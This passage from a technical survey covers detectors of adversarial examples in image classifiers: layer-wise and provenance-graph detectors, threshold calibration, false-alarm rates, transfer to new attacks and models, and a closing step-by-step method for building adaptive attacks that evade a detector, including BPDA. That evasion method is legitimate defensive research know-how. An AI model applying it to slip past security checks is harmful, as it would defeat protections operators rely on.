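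Suppose the output after layer 3 favours "cat" and the output after layer 4 favours "dog". Each is ordinary by itself, but a sudden switch between them might be rare in clean images. NIC checks for such unusual switches and also checks the activation values at each layer separately. Ben Hmida and Khan object that the added output layers only approximate what the classifier does and may introduce redundancy that makes detection harder.

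### Evidence that changes grow between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, propose a detector based on how a small change to the image grows as it passes through the network. Let z_k be the activations at layer k, with z₀ the image itself and the logits at the end, and let D_k be the number of values in z_k. For an image x and a changed version x′, they define the size of the change and its growth from one layer to the next as

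d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k  and  A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Before looking at any attacks, they set an upper bound on normal growth at each step using harmless changes to images. They then compared attacks with random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, using four networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On average, growth exceeded the bound at one or more steps for 87.5% of attacked pairs and only 3.6% of harmless ones. For attacks, the step with the most growth accounted for 70% of the total across all steps.

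The first result is not very surprising. Multiplying the growth at every step gives the change in the logits divided by the change in the pixels, and this ratio must be high for an adversarial example because a small change to the pixels has to change the label. For example, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives d₀ of about 0.001. If the logits change from (5, 2, 1) to (1, 7, 2), their average squared change is 14, about 14,000 times as large. With only four steps, at least one must multiply the change by about 11 or more. A crop or flip changes the pixels much more and usually changes the logits much less, so its growth can stay small at every step.

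Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a more demanding comparison, and the 3.6% average doesn't show the result for noise alone. The 70% figure also depends on adding the growth factors, which gives the largest one heavy weight. If a change grows by factors of 2, 2 and 10 in turn, the last step accounts for 71% of the sum, even though the first two together multiply the change by 4.

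A detector can't calculate this growth because it has only the incoming image, not the clean original. Yun and colleagues therefore need a different measurement for detection.

### Recovery Testing

Their main score, Recovery Testing, checks whether the early layers fit the last one:

1. Choose several hidden layers before the last one. For each, train a small network on clean images to reconstruct the layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer.
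2. For a new image, run the classifier and reconstruct the same layers.
3. At each layer k, compute the squared reconstruction error e_k.
4. Combine the average error with a measure of how much the error is concentrated in a few layers.

When an attack makes the classifier label a cat image "dog", the early layers may still contain mostly cat-like features while the last layer looks dog-like. The small networks have learned which early features usually go with a dog-like last layer, so their reconstructions don't match the actual features. In the two-unit example, the network would learn to reconstruct A by copying B and would be wrong on every attacked image.

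With n reconstructed layers, the score is

RT(x) = ( log n − H(p) ) · log( (1/n) Σ_k e_k )

Here p is the softmax of the errors and H(p) is its entropy, which is highest when the errors are all equal. If three layers each have an error of 0.5, the first bracket is zero, so the score is zero. If the errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, the first bracket is 0.73, the logarithm of the average error is 0.41, and the score is 0.30.

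The score depends on the scale of the activations. If the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and concentrating the error in one layer lowers the score instead of raising it. Softmax also exaggerates small relative differences between large errors. For errors of 100, 100 and 105, it assigns almost 99% of the total to the third layer. The detector still works if clean images have fairly consistent scores, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that one layer has an unusually large error.

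### The companion logit test

Recovery Testing can't check the logits because there is no later layer to reconstruct them from. Yun and colleagues also found some Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack images whose growth stayed within the normal bound at every step. So they added a second score, Logit-layer Testing, which slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden layers.

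The detector uses between one and six learned transformations. Each starts by leaving the image unchanged, and training on clean images then adjusts it to change the hidden activations while keeping the output stable. For each transformation, Δz is the average squared change in the chosen hidden layers. Δℓ is the squared distance between the transformed image's class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out small constants, the score is the average over the transformations of

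log( H · Δℓ / Δz )

where H is the entropy of the class probabilities for the original image. A high score means that the output is unstable compared with the hidden layers.

The entropy term gives more weight to images near a decision boundary, so the score has the same problem that confidence had earlier. The entropy is 0.27 for the clean cat image (logits 5, 2, 1). It rises to 0.88 for the attack that stops at the boundary (logits 3, 3.1, 1) but falls to 0.057 for the confident attack (logits 1, 7, 2). To score as high as the clean image, the confident attack's output would have to be almost five times as unstable, relative to its hidden layers, as the clean image's.

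To combine the two tests, the detector converts each score to a percentile among clean images, then to the matching value on a standard normal curve, and adds the squares of these values. A Recovery Testing score at either the 2.5th or the 97.5th percentile contributes about 3.84. The combined detector therefore flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, which partly makes up for the scale problem in Recovery Testing. Flagging low scores may also help against attacks that make the output look too stable.

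The table shows AUCs for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, against attackers unaware of the detector. LID was trained on the same attacks it was tested on, while the other two detectors were trained only on clean images.

| Attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 97.5% | 73.6% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 98.6% | 68.0% |
| AutoAttack | 99.99% | 99.6% | 56.3% |
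| Square | 85.4% | 97.5% | 85.9% |

The two tests complement each other, particularly on Square, where the combined score had an AUC of 96.0%. But combining them can also lower the AUC. For Carlini-Wagner images on ImageNet, it was 92.2% for Recovery Testing, 94.1% for the logit test, and 91.2% for both together.

LID's results here should be treated with some caution as a baseline. Its AUC for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was far higher in the *GraN* and ML-LOO experiments, above 97% in both. The experiments used different networks and settings, so the figures may all be correct, but the gap between LID and Recovery Testing may depend a good deal on the setup.

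### A graph of the important units

A graph can record which units were active and how the network connects them, but its nodes can also be images. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) build a graph from the new image and selected clean and adversarial reference images. This graph shows where the new image lies relative to others, as LID does, but not how activity passes through the network.

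For graphs of units, a tiny network with six of them is enough to show the main ideas. P and Q are in the first layer, R and S are in the second, and the last two units are the logits:

| Unit | How the network computes it | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | From the pixels | 3 | 2 |
| Q | From the pixels | 1 | 1.5 |
| R | ReLU(P − Q) | 2 | 0.5 |
| S | ReLU(2Q − P) | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 2R + 0.5S | 4 | 1.5 |
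| Dog | 0.5R + 2S | 1 | 2.25 |

The attack changes P and Q only moderately, but it switches S on and changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

CIGA (2024) keeps only the units that matter most to the prediction. It finds them with relevance propagation, which starts with the predicted class's logit and passes it backwards, dividing it among the units that contributed. In a simple version, a unit k with relevance R_k passes to unit i in the layer before it

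R_k · aᵢ max(wᵢₖ, 0) / Σ_h a_h max(w_hk, 0)

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k. For the clean image, the logit of 4 for "cat" goes entirely to R, since S is off, and then to P, since Q has a negative weight. The important path is P → R → cat. For the attacked image, S gets 2 of the 2.25 points of relevance and passes them to Q, so the main path becomes Q → S → dog.

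Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepProv* that CIGA uses this procedure to identify important units for clean inputs, then trains one-class classifiers to detect anomalies. They object that it ignores units that relevance propagation marks as unimportant. This could matter for an attack like the one above. S reveals the attack but has no relevance in the clean image, so a detector that chose its units only from clean images of this kind would leave S out. But if a detector keeps every active unit, it has to learn to ignore more irrelevant activity.

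In *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023) also build a graph from relevance propagation, but select connections instead of units. They use a fuller formula that treats negative weights separately, and keep the 1% of connections with the highest relevance. They summarise the graph by each unit's degree (its outgoing minus incoming connections), a measure of how many other units are nearby, and the relevance of the connections between the last two layers.

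One detector is a logistic regression on these summaries. The other compares each unit's degree in the image being tested with its degrees in known clean and attacked images. Suppose a unit's degree is 3. If its degrees were 3, 4 and 5 in clean images, the average difference is 1. If they were 0, 1 and 2 in attacked images, the average difference is 2. The detector adds these averages over a selected set of units and divides the clean total by the attacked total. With only this unit, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests a clean image.

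Nwaigwe and colleagues argue that detector-aware attacks are very difficult because the hard cut-off at 1% has no useful derivative. But attackers can use a smooth approximation of the cut-off, as they have for other detectors with hard thresholds.

### Building an inference provenance graph

An inference provenance graph keeps all the active units, whether or not relevance propagation marks them as important. Ben Hmida and colleagues introduced the idea in *DeepProv*, borrowing it from computer security, where analysts use records of processes, files and network connections to trace how an intrusion happened. *NeuroTrace* uses the same kind of graph specifically for detection. The procedure has four steps:

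1. **Record the activations.** Run the classifier on an image and store each unit's activation. In a fully connected layer, a unit has a single value. In a convolutional layer, each channel (one feature map) is a unit and has a whole grid of values. *NeuroTrace* summarises the grid by its mean, its L2 norm and a sparsity ratio.
2. **Drop the weak units.** *DeepProv* keeps a unit if the activation function switches it on. *NeuroTrace* keeps it if the size of its recorded features is at least a threshold τ.
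3. **Join the remaining units.** Add an edge wherever the network connects two of them, and label it with the learned weight. *NeuroTrace* combines the weights of a convolution into one value per pair of channels, and gives operations without weights, such as pooling, an edge value of 1.
4. **Classify the graph.** Train a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node using information from its neighbours, on graphs from clean and attacked images.

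Take the six-unit network again, with τ set to 0.6. For the clean image this removes S, and for the attacked image it removes R:

| Image | Units kept (activation) | Edges (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | P (3), Q (1), R (2), cat (4), dog (1) | P→R (1), Q→R (−1), R→cat (2), R→dog (0.5) |
| Attacked | P (2), Q (1.5), S (1), cat (1.5), dog (2.25) | P→S (−1), Q→S (2), S→cat (0.5), S→dog (2) |

A simple graph network could classify the graphs by adding to each unit's activation the average activation of the units that feed into it. In the clean graph, R becomes 2 + 2 = 4, "cat" becomes 6 and "dog" becomes 3, and the average over all five units is 3.4. The same calculation gives 2.4 for the attacked graph, so a threshold of 3 would separate these two images. The network in *NeuroTrace* works the same way, but it learns how to combine 128 numbers per unit and updates them in three rounds before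 averaging over the whole graph.

*DeepProv* trained such classifiers mainly to learn how to repair the original model. Ben Hmida and colleagues report 99% accuracy in telling apart graphs from different settings, such as clean and adversarial ones. They then looked for the units and edges that most influenced the graph classifier. Their repairs switch off units that are active only under attack and move other units towards their usual values on clean images. Repairing a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. The same graphs can therefore be used both to detect and reject images and to change the original classifier's behaviour without changing its weights.

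### What the edges can add

The weight from P to R is 1 for every image, clean or attacked. For a given set of active units, the trained network alone determines the edges and their weights, so all the information specific to the image comes from the activations.

A provenance graph contains no more information about the image than a complete record of the activations, and usually contains less, because it leaves out weak units and summarises each channel. But it also gives the detector the network's wiring, which a classifier such as the alarm model in Dense-Layer-Analysis would have to learn from examples. This might let the detector learn from fewer images, or help it find relationships that a classifier on a plain list of activations would miss.

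In the two-unit example, if an edge joins A and B, one update can give B two new values, ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A). Their sum is 0 when the units agree and 1 when they disagree, so it detects the attack perfectly. After three rounds of updates, though, each node's values reflect only units within three connections of it. In a deep network, information from distant layers therefore combines mainly in the final average.

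It's also unclear how much the edge weights matter in *NeuroTrace*. The update rule that Ben Hmida and Khan give combines the features of neighbouring units but doesn't include the weights. They list the position and type of each node's layer as extra information, but nothing that identifies the unit itself. The two example graphs above have the same shape, with two units feeding one unit that feeds two logits. If the implementation follows the printed rule, the detector could tell them apart only by their activations, not by whether the signal went through S or R.

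The reported graph sizes suggest that shape may also carry little information in practice. For the CIFAR-10 residual network, the graphs averaged 2,330 nodes for each of FGSM, PGD and Square, and their average edge counts differed by less than 0.2%. Either the threshold removed very few units or it removed about the same number for every attack.

The way *NeuroTrace* measures activity might explain this. A channel whose activations are all zero has a mean and norm of 0, and if the sparsity ratio is the share of zeros, its sparsity ratio is 1. The vector of these three numbers has length 1, so the channel would stay in the graph at any threshold up to 1. Nearly every image would then produce the same graph structure, and the detector would have to distinguish clean images from attacked ones by the values stored at the nodes.

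## Setting the threshold, and what changes with new attacks, data and models

Clean inputs are enough to set a detector's threshold for a chosen false-positive rate (FPR), but they don't show how many attacks the detector will catch. The threshold may no longer give the chosen FPR if the clean data or the classifier changes.

### Choosing a threshold from clean scores

Yun and colleagues set the threshold for their detector as follows:

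1. Train the detector and fix every part of it.
2. Score n clean images that played no part in step 1, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target FPR of α, take the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag any new input that scores higher than this.

With 999 clean scores and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score (1,000 × 0.95 = 950), which leaves 49 scores above it. A new clean image's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the image only if its score is in the top 50, which happens 5% of the time.

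This argument works for any distribution of scores and any detector, including a useless one. A detector that gave every image a random score would flag 5% of clean images and 5% of attacked ones. The argument does require exchangeability, which here means that future clean images resemble the calibration images, so that a new image is no more likely to rank high than an old one.

The calibration set also needs at least 99 images for a target of 1%. With only 50, the rule sets the threshold at the 51st score, which doesn't exist, so the detector never flags anything.

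Even then, 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that, with n calibration images and a target FPR of α, the standard deviation of the FPR across sets is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), if no scores are tied and (n + 1)α is a whole number. For a target of 5%, this is about 0.7 percentage points with 999 images and 2.2 points with 99. Yun and colleagues got fairly similar results on CIFAR-10. Over 100 random calibration sets of 100 images, the FPR had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and it was above 8.3% in the worst 5% of cases. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.59 points.

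### Why AUC is not enough

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The detector raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. On a test set with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be real.

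AUC doesn't show this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are and it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose detector A scores half of all attacked images above every clean image and ranks the other half randomly among the clean images. Its AUC is 75%, and it catches about half the attacks at an FPR of 1%. Detector B scores every attacked image above 90% of clean images but below the other 10%. Its AUC is 90%, but it catches no attacks at an FPR of 1%.

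Real detectors can also miss many more attacks at strict thresholds. For FGSM with a budget of 8/255, the combined detector of Yun and colleagues caught 95% of attacked images at an FPR of 10%, 87% at 5% and 58% at 1%. For AutoAttack, the AUC in their main comparison is 99.99%, but a separate test with the same budget, dataset and type of network gives a TPR of 89% at an FPR of 5% and 94% at 50%. Those rates would limit the AUC to about 96%, so the two tests must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

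For half the alarms in the million-input example to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, and setting a threshold that strict would take more than 11,000 clean scores. With 999 scores, the strictest possible threshold is the highest score, which a new clean input exceeds one time in 1,000, so the detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) finds that most machine-learning detectors still have FPRs of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still preferred having analysts sift through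 false alarms to missing real attacks.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are real) alongside the TPR, computing AUC only over FPRs that users could tolerate, and stating how much work the false alarms would create. For systems that test many inputs at once, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests a related target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false.

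Whether a detector is worth using depends on how common attacks are and how harmful each kind of error is. Yun and colleagues count a clean image as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector accepts it. They score attacked images by robust accuracy with detection. For FGSM, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the classifier and detector together handled 91.8% of clean images and 71.4% of attacked images correctly. The classifier alone handled 92.5% and 25.8% correctly.

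By these figures, adding the detector raises overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than about 1.6% of inputs. With 100 attacks in a million inputs, it would lose about 7,200 clean images that the classifier would have got right, and save about 46 attacked ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does nearly 160 times as much harm as a lost clean image, which might be true for a malware scanner but probably not for a photo album.

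### Attacks missing from the training set

A threshold set on clean scores gives the same FPR whatever the attack, but the TPR varies with the attack. Yun and colleagues tested this by training detectors either on all the attacks or on a set that left out the attacks used in the test. They followed an experiment in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which trained only on Carlini-Wagner images when testing on unseen attacks. The table gives AUCs for LID, which uses an image's distances to its neighbours at each layer, and for the latent neighbourhood graph (LNG) of Abusnaina and colleagues, which compares the image with stored clean and adversarial images.

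| Detector and dataset | Attack | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, ImageNet | FGSM | 99.24% | 90.32% |
| LID, ImageNet | PGD | 98.09% | 52.56% |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 67.98% | 61.33% |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | Square | 85.94% | 66.18% |
| LNG, ImageNet | PGD | 98.42% | 89.61% |
| LNG, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 99.88% | 98.51% |
| LNG, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 91.39% | 63.14% |
| LNG, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 84.03% | 58.47% |
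| LNG, CIFAR-10 | Square | 98.82% | 94.71% |

On ImageNet, LID went from detecting PGD almost perfectly to doing little better than guessing. LNG lost little on FGSM and Square but did badly on PGD and AutoAttack, although Abusnaina and colleagues had reported state-of-the-art results for it on unseen attacks. The detectors in the seen case also trained on a wider variety of attacks, so the comparison changes two things at once. Leaving out one attack at a time would be a cleaner test.

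*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests network intrusion detectors on types of attack missing from their training data. These are ordinary attacks on computers, not adversarial examples. At an FPR of 1%, a detector built from decision trees caught 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen brute-force attacks. Results also varied so much between training runs that a single run can be very misleading. One neural network caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four.

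### Why detectors learn the marks of one attack

A supervised detector learns whatever best separates the clean and attacked examples in its training set, which may be a by-product of one attack. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), the paper that introduced LID, Ma, Li and colleagues also tested a detector based on the classifier's uncertainty. They trained it on a one-step attack like FGSM and tested it on BIM-b, the version of BIM that keeps going after the label changes. Its AUC was 2.65%, which means it almost always ranked attacked images as safer than clean ones. The detector had learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but BIM-b makes the classifier unusually certain. Only 4% of BIM-b images had a higher uncertainty than normal examples, compared with at least 74.7% for the other attacks.

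Training on more kinds of attack helps only if the detector can represent what they have in common. In the *GraN* example, the gradient factor was 0.081 for the clean image, 0.68 for the attack that stopped at the boundary and 0.012 for the confident attack. Because the clean value lies between the other two, a single threshold on this factor can separate either attack from the clean image, but not both.

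Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that training on more varied adversarial images could make a LID detector worse. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images with κ = 0, the lowest confidence setting, caught 89% of new images made the same way. A detector trained on five confidence settings together caught only 45% of those images. Both detectors caught 43% of the more confident images made with κ = 20.

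They also attacked a different network and passed the resulting images to the protected one. On CIFAR-10, LID caught 1% of the least confident Carlini-Wagner images, but the protected classifier labelled 96% of them correctly, so few of the missed images caused errors. The results on MNIST were worse. The classifier labelled less than 2% of the most confident images from the EAD attack correctly and LID caught 31%, so about two-thirds of the images were both mislabelled and undetected.

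Some supervised detectors transfer to attacks they weren't trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one trained only on PGD images that still separated clean images well from those of four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports that its own detector transferred well from a one-step attack, while a competing detector worked only on close variants of that attack. The paper suggests that making the features of the training attack more uniform can harm transfer, because the detector then fits that attack too closely.

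Tests like these are most informative when they cover many pairs of attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differ. Ben Hmida and Khan train on white-box attacks and test on black-box ones, then do the reverse.

### What training on clean data alone costs

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) argues against using adversarial training images, because detectors built for particular attacks rely on the developer knowing the type of attack and sometimes its settings. Training on clean data alone avoids this problem, but the detector then can't learn which kinds of unusual behaviour matter.

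Suppose a detector measures ten independent signals, each normally distributed in clean images with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises the first signal by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. A detector trained on this attack can flag images whose first signal is above 1.645, which gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 91%. Clean images don't show which signal the attack changes, so a detector trained only on them might use the sum of the squares of all ten. At the same FPR it catches only about 49% of the attacked images, because random variation in the other nine signals hides the change.

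If the attacker raises the second signal instead, the supervised detector catches 5%, no better than chance. If the attacker lowers the first signal by 3, the supervised detector catches almost nothing. The detector trained on clean data still catches 49% in both cases.

Clean data also contain unusual but harmless inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* explains that, in network traffic, a detector trained on normal data with an FPR of 1% catches an attack only if it ranks the attack as more unusual than 99% of normal inputs.

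Some detectors trained this way still perform well. On ImageNet, the combined detector of Yun and colleagues had an AUC of 99.99% for PGD, against 52.56% for LID in the unseen case. BEYOND, the detector of He and colleagues, compares an image with 50 altered copies of it, using a separate network trained on unlabelled images. It flags the image if the copies' labels or internal representations differ too much from the original's. Its AUC was about 99% for every attack in their main CIFAR-10 comparison. With another network and a budget of 8/255, however, it caught 83% of PGD images at an FPR of 5%, and on ImageNet it caught only 61% of FGSM images. BEYOND also adds a lot of overhead to a small classifier, because its extra network has about 12 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison.

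A detector trained on clean images can still depend on known attacks if its developer uses them to choose its settings. Yun and colleagues compared layer choices by their AUC on attacked test images. Using the same starting layer for both parts of their detector, instead of choosing each separately, lowered the average AUC by about one point. This tuning therefore can't explain most of the gap between their detector and LID on unseen attacks, but it does mean the attacks were not entirely unseen during development.

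### When the clean data change

If future clean images differ from the calibration images, the FPR guarantee no longer applies. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for an FPR of 5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then altered clean images in five ways. They also recalibrated the threshold on images with each alteration, keeping the rest of the detector the same.

| Change to the clean images | FPR with the original threshold | FPR after recalibration |
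|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The detector might therefore reject most pictures from a customer who switched to a low-resolution camera. Stricter thresholds can exceed their intended FPR by a larger factor. When Yun and colleagues added random noise of up to 32/255 without changing the classifier's predictions, a threshold set for an FPR of 5% flagged 17.5% of images, and one set for 1% flagged 12.4%.

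Recalibration restores the FPR by raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through. For pixelated images, the threshold has to rise above most of the scores the detector used to flag. The recalibration results include no TPRs, so they don't show how many attacks the detector would still catch.

A related experiment by the same group gives a rough idea of how many more attacks are missed when the threshold is set on more varied images. It used the growth of changes between layers, which a detector in use can't measure. With a threshold set only on flipped images, this method caught 98% of attacks but flagged 24% of cropped images and 23% of noisy ones. Setting the threshold on a mixture of flipped, cropped and noisy images kept the FPR between 4% and 6% for all three, but the TPR fell to 88%.

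Recalibration also needs clean images from the new setting, but images collected from a live service may include attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that such contamination usually makes a detector flag too few images. Suppose the threshold is the 950th lowest of 999 calibration scores, and the 20 highest scores come from attacked images. Only 29 clean scores then lie above the threshold, so the real FPR is about 3%, not 5%, and the detector misses more attacks because the threshold is higher. If the attacked images have unusually low scores, as confident attacks do with the energy score, the FPR instead rises slightly above its target.

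### When the classifier is replaced

Changing the classifier causes a more basic problem for detectors that use hidden layers. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so a detector that learned to use unit 7 in one would read the wrong unit in the other. In practice, separately trained networks differ in much more than order. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained four older detectors on attacks against one network, ResNet-18, and tested them on attacks against another. Their accuracy was between 49% and 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

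The simplest solution is to train a new detector. For a detector like that of Yun and colleagues, this requires only clean images, but a supervised detector also needs new attacked ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to reuse part of the old detector instead. Their detector works as follows:

1. Take the activations at four stages of the classifier and average each feature map to a single number.
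2. Use a small trained layer to convert each stage's averages into a list of 128 numbers. These four lists are the nodes of a graph.
3. Join the nodes according to how similar their lists are, using the cosine between them and treating negative values as zero. Each node's connection to itself has a strength of 2, made up of its cosine of 1 with itself and an added 1. Each node's connections are then scaled to sum to 1.
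4. Update each node twice using the others, then pass a summary of the nodes and connections to a small network that gives the probability of an attack.

If the first node's cosines with the other three are 0.5, 0 and −0.2, it gives 80% of its weight to itself and 20% to the second node. The score depends on how the stages relate to each other, so this is a cross-layer detector. But its graph is much simpler than a provenance graph, because it has only four nodes and doesn't follow the classifier's connections.

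When a new classifier replaces the old one, GraphRectify keeps steps 3 and 4 unchanged and trains new layers for step 2. It also runs the old classifier on the same image and uses its nodes as a reference. If v is a node from the new classifier and s is the matching node from the old one, the corrected node is

v + 0.1 · tanh( R(v, s) )

where R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't move any of the 128 numbers by more than 0.1.

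Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested transfers between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a small network of a different design. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has fewer labelled images), and gave the detector between 1% and 100% of the training data for the new classifier. All test attacks were detector-aware, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the average AUCs.

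| Attack | GraphRectify | New detector from scratch | Old detector, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.6% | 83.6% | 26.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 87.4% | 81.0% | 28.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner style, 40 steps | 88.5% | 83.5% | 32.6% |
| PGD with adaptive steps, 100 steps | 91.2% | 87.7% | 31.9% |
| Average | 87.7% | 84.0% | 29.9% |

GraphRectify's advantage was largest for the move to MobileNetV2 (85.0% against 78.1%) and on SVHN (93.8% against 81.9%). With only 1% of the data, the new detector did better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that this is too little data to fit the corrections reliably. On STL-10, 1% of the data is about 90 images, which fit in one training batch, so five passes would have given the detector only about five updates.

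The AUCs for the old detector are low partly because the attacks were designed to lower its score. Even if a detector's scores were uninformative on the new classifier, an attack that lowered them would make attacked images look safer than clean ones and push the AUC below 50%. For MobileNetV2, the unadapted detector also had randomly initialised layers in step 2 wherever the sizes of the two networks' stages didn't match, so its AUC of 14.1% is weak evidence of how well learned detectors transfer.

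It's less clear that reusing the old detector is what makes GraphRectify succeed. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the corrections but kept the old graph module, the average AUC was 81.9%, lower than for a detector trained from scratch. Keeping the corrections without the old classifier's nodes also gave 81.9%. The improvement therefore depends on running the old classifier alongside the new one, which adds the old classifier's full computation to every prediction. A new detector trained on both classifiers' activations would be a fairer comparison, but they didn't test one.

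The old classifier's nodes may also have made the attacks weaker. GraphRectify detaches these nodes during training, so gradients don't pass back through the old classifier, and the paper describes them as detached when the detector is in use too. If the attacks used the same code, their gradients left out how changes to the image affect these nodes. The paper doesn't say whether the attacks restored this part of the gradient.

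The pattern in the table is another reason for doubt. An attack with 100 steps should evade a detector at least as well as one with a single step, but GraphRectify's AUC was highest against the 100-step attack and lowest against FGSM. The reason may be that the attack maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty for being detected, and the classifier's loss can grow without limit. Suppose two images both get the wrong label, one with a classifier loss of 10 and a detector penalty of 5, the other with 2 and 0.1. The first scores higher, at 5 against 1.9, although the detector gives it a 99% probability of being an attack and the second only about 10%. A better attack might therefore lower GraphRectify's AUC considerably.

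Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which gave the detector an accuracy of 70.8%. They don't report its TPR at a low FPR. A developer could set a better threshold by using the ranking rule above with clean images and the new classifier.

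## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

The doubts about *GraphRectify* apply to any detector-aware test. An attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the attack is badly built, and the detection rate alone doesn't show which. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues note that almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed around the specific defence, in 2017. About a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Most of the thirteen defences they studied had already been tested this way, but they circumvented all thirteen. Researchers testing a new defence had often reused an attack that beat an older one without adapting it.

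### How to build the test

1. State what the attacker knows and how much they may change the input. The usual choice is an attacker who knows the classifier, the detector and the threshold, but not the random numbers that a randomised detector will draw.
2. Write one objective that rewards both a wrong label and a low detector score, such as L(x′, y) − λ · s(x′). Here L is the classifier's loss, s is the detector's score and λ is a weight. The attack raises this objective while staying within the budget.
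3. Find the parts of the detector that block gradients, such as rounding or counting, and replace them with smooth approximations. If the detector uses random noise, average the gradient over many draws.
4. Run the attack with several values of λ, several random starting points, and enough steps that adding more makes no difference. Count the defence as beaten on an image if any attempt succeeds.
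5. Repeat the test with an attack that uses no gradients, and let it query the detector's score as well as the classifier's.
6. Set the threshold on clean images, then report the bypass rate and the robust accuracy with detection at that false-positive rate (FPR).

In step 2, it helps to stop rewarding the attack for a goal it has already met. Carlini and Wagner did this when they attacked a detector that flags images with unlikely activations. Their penalty fell to zero once an image looked more likely than half of the training images, so making it look even more normal earned no further reward.

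For step 3, the standard technique is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Suppose a detector rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1 before scoring the image. Values of 0.37 and 0.38 both become 0.4, so the gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker uses the real rounding to compute the score, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged. Using this approximation for the score as well made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

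Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate this work, since no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automates part of it by searching for a good attack on a given defence. The tool was tested on 24 defences. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. Experts still have to supply the tool's components, so a detector with an unusual score may need a new component.

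### When the two goals conflict

The weight λ is hard to choose because a change that helps with one of the attacker's goals can hurt the other. Suppose an image has only two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss is (3, 1), and the gradient of the detector's score is (1, 0). The attacker wants to raise the loss and lower the score, but increasing the first pixel raises both.

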